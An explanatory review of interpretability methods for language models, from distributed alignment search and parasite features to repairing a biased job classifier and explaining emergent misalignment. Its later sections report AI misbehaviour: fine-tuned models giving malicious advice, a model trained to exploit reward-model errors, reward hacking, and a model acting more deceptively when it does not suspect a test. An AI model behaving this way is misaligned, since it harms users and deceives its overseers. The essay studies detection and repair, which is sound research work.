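This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If you rescale it to length one, the output is exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes too, because the network's output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works on a real MLP block with 768 outputs.

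Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of prompts in the MLP block, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. The logit gap can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues chose this measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with an effect this large would change the answer.

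In the factual recall experiment, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction probably overfits, and that it tests only an uninteresting algorithm that returns the source's answer.

The two sides disagree less about practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP neurons. Neither side would conclude that the MLP block stores the variable. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the block could contain two subspaces that carry the information and normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in a great many blocks. The result with random weights supports their view, because training can't have created the cancelling subspaces there.

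### Activations that no input produces

The swap in the two-dimensional example works by creating an activation, $(0, 1)$, that neither input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often create activations that no input produces. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Replacing the first entry of $(0, 1)$ with the first entry of $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping entries will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

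They found the same problem in language models with three common methods: shifting activations along a difference in means, replacing them with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than natural ones differed from each other.

Moving an activation outside its natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it triggers a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use or changes behaviour in untested situations. Whether it matters also depends on the claim, since a shift that has no effect on the final answer could still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

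Grant and colleagues propose training the alignment map with a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from Boundless DAS without reducing its accuracy. Applying the penalty only to the variable's subspace also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present this as a first step, since it reduces all divergence without identifying which kinds are harmful.

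### What if the alignment map can be anything?

DAS uses rotations, so it can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. An obvious remedy is a more flexible alignment map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

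- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. They also prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second condition, if the arithmetic is exact.

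The carry in 17 + 25 roughly illustrates why the theorem holds. Each problem produces a unique activation, so a flexible enough map can compute the carry for 17 + 25, which is 1, from its activation and store it in a separate coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 0, the map's inverse can return an activation that makes the network output 32. Because the map does the arithmetic, the network only needs to be able to output "32".

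To see whether training could find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the person who receives something, and the variable was the order in which the names appear. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, but the maps could still match them to the algorithm.

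The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps became nearly perfect only once training had finished. The performance of simpler maps therefore tracked the model's ability much more closely.

Flexible maps can also hide evidence about where a network stores a variable. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, the IIA of linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the results of the two comparisons were no longer easy to separate there. The drop disappeared when nonlinear maps were used.

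This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. A low IIA with linear maps may just mean that the network stores the variable nonlinearly, while a high IIA with more complex maps may just mean that the map has learned the task. Researchers have not agreed on how complex a map may be. Probes raised the same problem, since a complex probe can memorise the labels. Controls such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels never fully settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly.

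The best reply to the theorem is that it proves only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. In the small network, no map scored far above 50% for an algorithm that stores only the first object. Sutter and colleagues' language-model maps had low IIA on names that had not appeared in training, so the perfect scores on random models probably depended on memorised names. Requiring a map to work on new inputs doesn't set a limit on its complexity, but it rules out the most extreme cases.

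### Parasite features

Using only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can connect a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated direction that steers outputs. They call the result a parasite feature.

If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map gives

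$$h = h_b + \bigl(r^\top (h_s - h_b)\bigr)\, w.$$

The vector $r$ determines what the swap reads from the two activations, and $w$ determines what it writes. The two vectors must be equal in a rotation, but they can differ in other linear maps as long as $r^\top w = 1$.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The second entry controls the next verb, which is singular if the entry is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are $(-1, -3)$ and $(1, -3)$. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 3)$, swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

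$$(-1, -3) + 2\,(1, 3) = (1, 3),$$

and the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb. A rotation could raise the second entry by at most 1, to −2, so the verb would stay singular.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups with a clear gap between them. Moving far enough along a second, non-parallel direction must reliably determine the output. Each group must also be compact enough that one map can make swaps between groups change the output while swaps within a group leave it unchanged. The two directions don't have to be related in the network's normal computation.

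They prove a similar theorem for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify a difference. Roughly, the gap between the groups has to be large compared with the whole range of activations along the steering direction, and each group has to be compact along both directions.

This differs from the earlier argument about MLP blocks in two ways. The separating direction can be in use, since a model may need gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction can be active in normal operation, since the model may use it whenever a subject is plural. Looking for idle parts or unnatural activations could therefore miss a parasite.

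### Gender, verbs and the carry

The experiments used maps slightly more general than DAS's rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates and swaps one of those two.

Sutter and colleagues first tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("The man next to the counter is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). They trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1b, swapping the learned coordinate at the subject strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect.

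The advantage of the richer maps varied between models. In Qwen2-1.5B's best layer, they raised the odds of the desired verb form about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold. Sutter and colleagues don't determine whether the rotations had found parasites there, but ordinary DAS could clearly produce the effect.

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite is harmless. The carry matters more, because researchers had good reason to look for it and DAS had done poorly on it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers using the richer map found a subspace in layer 20 that could change the tens digit as predicted, and they might have thought they had found the missing carry.

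To check whether the model needs this subspace, Sutter and colleagues removed its two dimensions. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. The learned subspace can therefore control the answer even though the model adds almost as well without it.

They also drew an "intervention landscape" by moving the activations of test problems to points across the two-dimensional plane and recording how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. For comparison, they drew the landscape for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

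The same carry signal could also change the answer by other amounts. Sutter and colleagues trained a separate map for every number from 1 to 9, and each gave the desired answer at least 96.6% of the time. Addition doesn't involve changing the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 isn't good evidence that the model uses a carry.

This case is strong but not conclusive. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that component. Sutter and colleagues also don't formally define "unrelated" directions. They argue that two directions are unrelated if they represent independent concepts, or if moving along one doesn't affect what the other does. The carry and the tens digit are not independent concepts, so the case depends on the geometry and the ablation. Llama might still encode the carry nonlinearly.

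Ordinary DAS, which is restricted to rotations, failed to find the carry, so the restriction prevented a false discovery in this experiment. The GPT-2 Medium result and the theorem for rotations make it risky to rely on the restriction elsewhere.

### Which checks catch which mistakes?

These studies suggest several checks beyond IIA, and each can miss something that another would catch.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
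|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace and measure accuracy | A subspace that can control the answer but that the network doesn't need | A network may compensate for losing a subspace it normally uses |
| Draw the intervention landscape | Inputs that separate along one direction while outputs change along another | Patterns that need more than a few dimensions to see |
| Test on unfamiliar names, words and templates | A map that has memorised its training material | Parasites and idle directions that generalise |
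| Repeat the search on an untrained network | A map flexible enough to do the task itself | Parasites that rely on a steering direction learned in training |

Removing the subspace is the most direct test of whether the network needs it, but the test works only if the network performs the task. It couldn't be applied to gender and verb number, because Pythia doesn't follow that rule.

An intervention on a variable the network does not use can succeed even on unfamiliar inputs. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Sutter and colleagues trained another such intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, so that a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the topic made the desired label about 37 times more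 likely relative to the other.

Testing an untrained network has a similar limitation. It would have exposed the nonlinear maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models. But a parasite depends on a direction that steers the output, and a random network may not have a suitable one. A linear map could therefore correctly fail on the untrained network and still find a parasite in the trained one. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the component under study, the MLP block. This detects a different mistake because the rest of the network stays trained.

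Tracing which components write to and read from a subspace provides more positive evidence that the network uses it. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the name-reading heads attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that supply the position information also write to Makelov and colleagues' direction. Feucht and colleagues' ablation of the neurons that write the sum gives their subspace similar support beyond the swap.

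## Have combined methods found or fixed faults in models?

An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, so practical results are a useful second test. Researchers who try to remove a classifier's bias can measure its accuracy on new data to see whether they succeeded, even if they misunderstood the cause. But finding, explaining and repairing a fault are different achievements. Ordinary testing often finds faults that nobody can explain, and a little extra training can repair a fault without anyone understanding its cause.

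### A job classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repaired a fault they had created on purpose. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the classifier's answers matched the person's job 67.7% of the time and their gender 81.9% of the time.

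Their repair procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the dictionary features that most affect the classifier. The researchers apply SAEs throughout the language model and treat each feature, and each SAE's reconstruction error, as a component of a circuit.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
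4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies while those features stay at zero.

The first step, mechanism analysis, estimates the effect of setting a feature's activation to zero by averaging ten gradients of the classifier's loss, much as Cheng and colleagues did for steering circuits. The second step is concept reading.

The researchers judged 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They removed 55 of 67 features from the circuit of the much smaller Pythia-70M. The table shows accuracy in percent on the balanced biographies. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

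| Method | Gemma, job | Gemma, worst group | Pythia, job | Pythia, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7 | 18.2 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.2 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 91.9 |

After SHIFT, the classifiers' answers matched gender only 51% to 54% of the time, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using such data.

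The concept bottleneck is a simpler method that gives the classifier only the similarities between the activation and a set of named concept vectors. In Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT that skips retraining. SHIFT with retraining did better than the concept bottleneck in both models, and is the fairer comparison because both methods train a classifier after restricting the inputs. Still, the concept bottleneck closed about four fifths of Gemma's gap in job accuracy without using a circuit.

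Marks and colleagues also removed the neurons most responsible for gender, which they picked using the balanced data. This worked much less well than removing features, and in Gemma it lowered the worst group's accuracy to 5.6%, because those neurons also helped to identify the job. Dictionary features did better here than in the benchmarks on countries and continents. However, the researchers removed equal numbers of neurons and features, although a concept usually involves many more neurons.

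The experiment is good evidence that SHIFT repaired a fault, but it doesn't show that SHIFT can find an unknown one, because the people judging the features already knew that gender was the problem. Someone who knew this could also have deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, or asked the language model directly for the person's job, but the experiment didn't compare SHIFT with either method.

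### How much of the circuit was necessary?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, found that a single SAE of a newer design was enough for good results. They applied the classifier directly to the SAE's output, so a feature's contribution no longer had to pass through later layers. Its score is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot \theta)\,(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}),$$

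where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $\theta$ is the classifier's direction, and the last bracket is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two classes. If $d_i \cdot \theta = 2$ and the averages are 3 and 1, the feature contributes 4 to the difference between the classes. This is the same arithmetic that splits a probe's score among heads and MLP blocks. For this repair, then, breaking down the classifier's own direction can replace most of the circuit analysis.

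Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human labels was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect agreement). SAEs that scored well with this judge usually also scored well without it (a correlation of 0.81). But the fast version without a judge picks features using a probe trained on gender labels, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage of not needing such labels.

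*SAEBench* (2025) turned the task into a standard score for SAEs:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

By this measure, SHIFT without retraining scored 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma in Marks and colleagues' experiments. Retraining produced nearly all of the remaining improvement on Gemma.

Two other studies repeated the job task with different tools. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SAEs specialised for a narrow domain raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. Part of the gain may come from how the study chose features. It used labelled data instead of a human judge, but its figures for the general SAE are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with human judgement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the test to Gemma-2-9B and used a different method to find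 circuits. This method matched or slightly beat SHIFT on job accuracy and kept gender accuracy near 50%, so the repair doesn't depend on one way of finding the features.

The full circuits are more useful for explaining a computation. For subject-verb agreement, about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The feature circuits also include error terms, which are whole vectors that nobody can interpret, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. In sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", some features detect that "girls" is plural and promote plural verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and help carry the number past "teacher". A probe for plural nouns wouldn't have revealed this second group.

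### A villain inside a fine-tuned model

A less artificial fault is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it through ordinary testing, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

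To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared dictionary features before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that can bring out malicious answers. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most and steered the original model with each one. They then selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

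The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Many of the other nine concerned sarcasm or fiction, and they had different effects. For example, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did lead to factual errors.

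Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including villains, who are likely to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a villain character, including its other habits. In another experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini. This supports the explanation because a reward carries far less information than a set of written examples, so it probably strengthened something the model already had.

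Here the feature descriptions identify the concept, and steering tests its effect. Together they give only part of the mechanism, because they don't show how fine-tuning activates the feature or how the feature changes later layers. Wang and colleagues say that circuit analysis may be needed to show this.

Simpler methods also revealed much of the explanation. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought, so a person reading the transcripts could have formed the same hypothesis. Soligo and colleagues found directions for emergent misalignment without an SAE. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler representation methods did, but they report no measurements comparing the two.

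Ordinary fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Anyone who knows that a model has this fault can therefore fix most of it without knowing about the persona feature.

The feature may be more useful for detection. Its activity separated all the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main experiments. It also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture had its own training run, so the results show that the feature is sensitive to bad data, but they don't establish that it can predict the same model's later behaviour. The researchers also knew in advance which feature to watch. When they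 ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

### Does the persona explanation hold in other models?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that features for the field itself would largely cancel out. They then read the descriptions of the features that changed most and chose 126 candidates.

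Steering with 25 of these, or 20%, caused misalignment. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Qwen, the best feature reached only 16%. The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it would steer, but its description helped predict this. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues ran this test, random features from the same top 200 had average misalignment rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their descriptions. Concept reading therefore narrowed the search considerably, though most features with suspicious descriptions caused little or no misalignment.

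Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature brought misalignment close to 1%, but the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently repair it across fields. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed also reduced misalignment. In Llama, strengthening one such feature, for statements about the assistant's role, reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. None of these changes made the models' answers more coherent. The main comparison was with random features, so it is unclear whether SAE features repaired the models better than a difference-in-means vector would have.

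Vetter and colleagues also looked for the training text that might have created the features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each feature responded and found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random. The content therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the way language models write. The experiment does not show whether such documents created the features.

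### Searching for an unknown fault

In all these cases, researchers knew what the fault was before they looked inside the model. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They add that the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce and that they could compare the model before and after a short period of training, which an auditor often can't do.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a harder test. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which score answers during training. This included exploiting the reward models' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model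 prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

This is evidence that access to more than a model's replies can help find a hidden fault. It doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had other tools. Searching the training data, which described the errors, was a strong alternative. The teams also only had to identify an objective, which they could do without tracing the circuit that carried it out or repairing the model.

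### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used concept reading to find representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), these representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and causally influence the model's output.

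Anthropic later used emotion probes on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Emotion Probes*, a page of unofficial notes on that model's system card, researchers record the residual stream while the model processes stories whose characters feel a given emotion, then use these activations to build a vector. Adding the vector shifts the model's preferences and behaviour in the expected direction. This method links the vector to an emotion and tests its influence, but doesn't show which components produce or use it.

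*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* disputes how far these representations resemble human emotions. Human emotions don't each have one uniform neural signature, and they reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations mostly adjust its output. That is a good reason not to read much into the label "emotion", but it matters less for safety monitoring. Activity along a "desperation" vector could still indicate that a model is about to cheat on an impossible task, though the signal would be worth using only if it were more reliable or came earlier than signs in the transcript.

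The Stanford Luo Lab's comment *how emotions affect llms* similarly treats a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention as useful for language models, but concludes that understanding the mechanism will require new analytical tools.

### Use in system cards

Anthropic tried three interpretability tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6: SAE features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In April, Anthropic followed with the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and risks.

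The Mythos assessment combined concept vectors with dictionary features. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same unofficial notes, describes an SAE trained at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to find which features mattered to the behaviour being studied. According to *Section 4b* of the notes, an automated system also checked samples of the model's training transcripts for features related to reward hacking, deception and distress.

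An emotion vector measures a state that researchers chose in advance, so they can compare its strength over a whole conversation. A large set of SAE features can point to a concept that nobody thought to measure. *Section 5* reports that Anthropic used both to study "answer thrashing", in which a model goes back and forth between answers, and cases where distress seemed to lead to reward hacking. The thrashing was already visible in the transcripts, so the tools helped more to explain those episodes than to find them.

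Reading transcripts would probably not have been enough to find one fault in Claude Opus 4.7. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report, says that the model mentioned it might be in a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. Yet when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its deceptive behaviour increased, and by more than in earlier models. This suggests that the model would be less honest than it looked in the ordinary tests if it did not suspect a test.

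Here concept reading located the representation, and the intervention tested its effect on behaviour. The result is a warning about the tests rather than a repair, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the problem before releasing the model. The suppression may also have damaged overlapping concepts, including ones that make a model honest. Suppressing unrelated directions of similar strength would show how much of the increase comes specifically from suppressing awareness of being tested.

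### Is mechanism analysis worth the effort?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the search for mechanistic explanations is mostly misguided, mainly because large models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a short list of parts. A model may take up terabytes, and an explanation that a person can follow has to leave out nearly all of that. The omissions will include rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

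The article also points to a poor record. Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs after disappointing results with probes. DeepMind researchers had earlier spent months studying a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, but the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The article recommends working with whole representations instead, an approach researchers have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

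The argument about compression is weaker than it seems. A safety team rarely needs to explain a whole model. Marks and colleagues, for example, had to understand only 46 features to repair their Gemma classifier. The argument also applies to the alternative favored in the article, since a single direction for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does and can also fail on rare inputs.

The complaint about practical results is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues' study appeared a month after the article, and they say it made them more optimistic about SAEs. But a few examples of good data repaired their model, and a single SAE was enough for the job classifier. The most useful step in these cases was usually finding a direction and testing it, which is close to what the article recommends.

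*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the two approaches as parts of one engineering process. In the work it covers, researchers often use probes to rank components that might matter, then use patching or ablation to test whether the model's behavior depends on them. On this view, mechanism analysis is worth the effort when a wrong guess about the cause would lead to the wrong repair. None of the cases above directly measures that benefit. One test would be to give two teams the same faulty model and the same amount of time, let only one of them trace mechanisms, and compare their repairs on inputs neither team had seen.

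## Do errors cancel or add up when methods are chained?

Errors can accumulate when methods are chained, with each method working on the previous one's output. For example, someone might label texts as toxic or harmless, train a probe on them, split its direction into dictionary features, draw a linearised graph of those features, and ablate the important ones. If each of these five steps is sound 90% of the time and they fail independently, all five are sound only 59% of the time. The other way to combine methods is to test one claim with two of them, so that the second can expose a mistake in the first. Most combined studies do some of both, so their reliability depends heavily on which errors the later steps can detect.

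### Labels that mix two concepts

Suppose every positive text in a sentiment dataset is about films and every negative one is about politics. If $s$ is the direction for sentiment and $t$ is the direction from politics to films, the difference in means is $s + t$, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* about methods that learn concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together, such a method won't recover either one separately.

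Test accuracy won't reveal this error if the test texts come from the same dataset. A graph aimed at the probe will trace the mixture of sentiment and topic, and ablating the direction will remove both. The dictionary is most likely to expose the problem, because a person might notice features that fire on film vocabulary. Palit and colleagues' truthfulness probe similarly turned out to depend on a feature for place names. The direct remedy is to collect negative film reviews and positive political articles, which no later step in the chain will supply.

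Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even very large dictionaries reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that public SAEs for small Pythia models of two sizes left between 6% and 22% of the variance unexplained.

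The error can be much worse on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. This failure is visible in the graph, but it is serious for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the important ones.

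Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how much a dictionary changes the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. Compared with transcoders, this reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations with SAE reconstructions at different layers. In Llama-3-8B, later layers had more accurate reconstructions, and the rest of the network amplified the remaining error less. The layers differed much less in GPT-2 small, so the effect has to be measured for each model.

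Some features may be accidents of a particular training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 9,800 of a transcoder's 32,000 features had a strong match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were close copies of single neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. A convincing description doesn't rule out an accident. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated descriptions can score well even on random structure.

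### Two omissions that cancelled

An attribution graph uses derivatives to predict small changes, but a dictionary feature can switch on or off abruptly. Li studied this mainly in TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ features with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second in the top two, so the second's activation falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A graph that assumes the same features stay active predicts only that the second will fall by 0.2.

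When Li removed a single feature at one layer, the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. For the main pair, the graph's predictions of the feature changes had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li then corrected the graph by adding the predicted change to every score and selecting the top features again. This reduced the error to 0.121.

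But the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li used both graphs to predict how removing a feature would change the model's preference between the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. The original graph was wrong by 0.146 logits on average and the corrected one by 0.285, which is worse than the error of 0.237 from predicting no change.

Removing a feature also changes the part of the next layer's activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the real model, this change offsets much of the jump caused by features switching on and off. The original graph left out both effects, so its two errors partly cancelled. The corrected graph included the jump but not the offset. Errors in a chain can therefore cancel, so improving one step without testing the whole chain may make the final answer worse.

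Li found that the errors did not cancel over a longer chain. When Li predicted a change across two blocks and translated it into dictionary features halfway, the error was 0.884 with the original graph and 0.999 with the corrected one. Staying in the residual stream until the end gave an error of 0.053, so nearly all the error came from the intermediate translation. The models were small, and the single-step problem was much milder for SAEs that keep every positive score (an error of 0.075). Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders also switch features on at a threshold, but Li did not test them.

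In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the real model and the linearised version that their graphs describe. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking connections, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's estimated influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first. I would therefore trust a graph to suggest which connections to test, but not to predict the size of an effect many layers later.

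### A test with the same blind spot

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which sometimes hides the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the prompt, but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year.

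Their follow-up experiments also kept attention at its original values while perturbing features, so they couldn't expose this gap. An ablation that lets attention change could expose it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a partial remedy. They split the two activations behind each attention score into features:

$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j \; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d'_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

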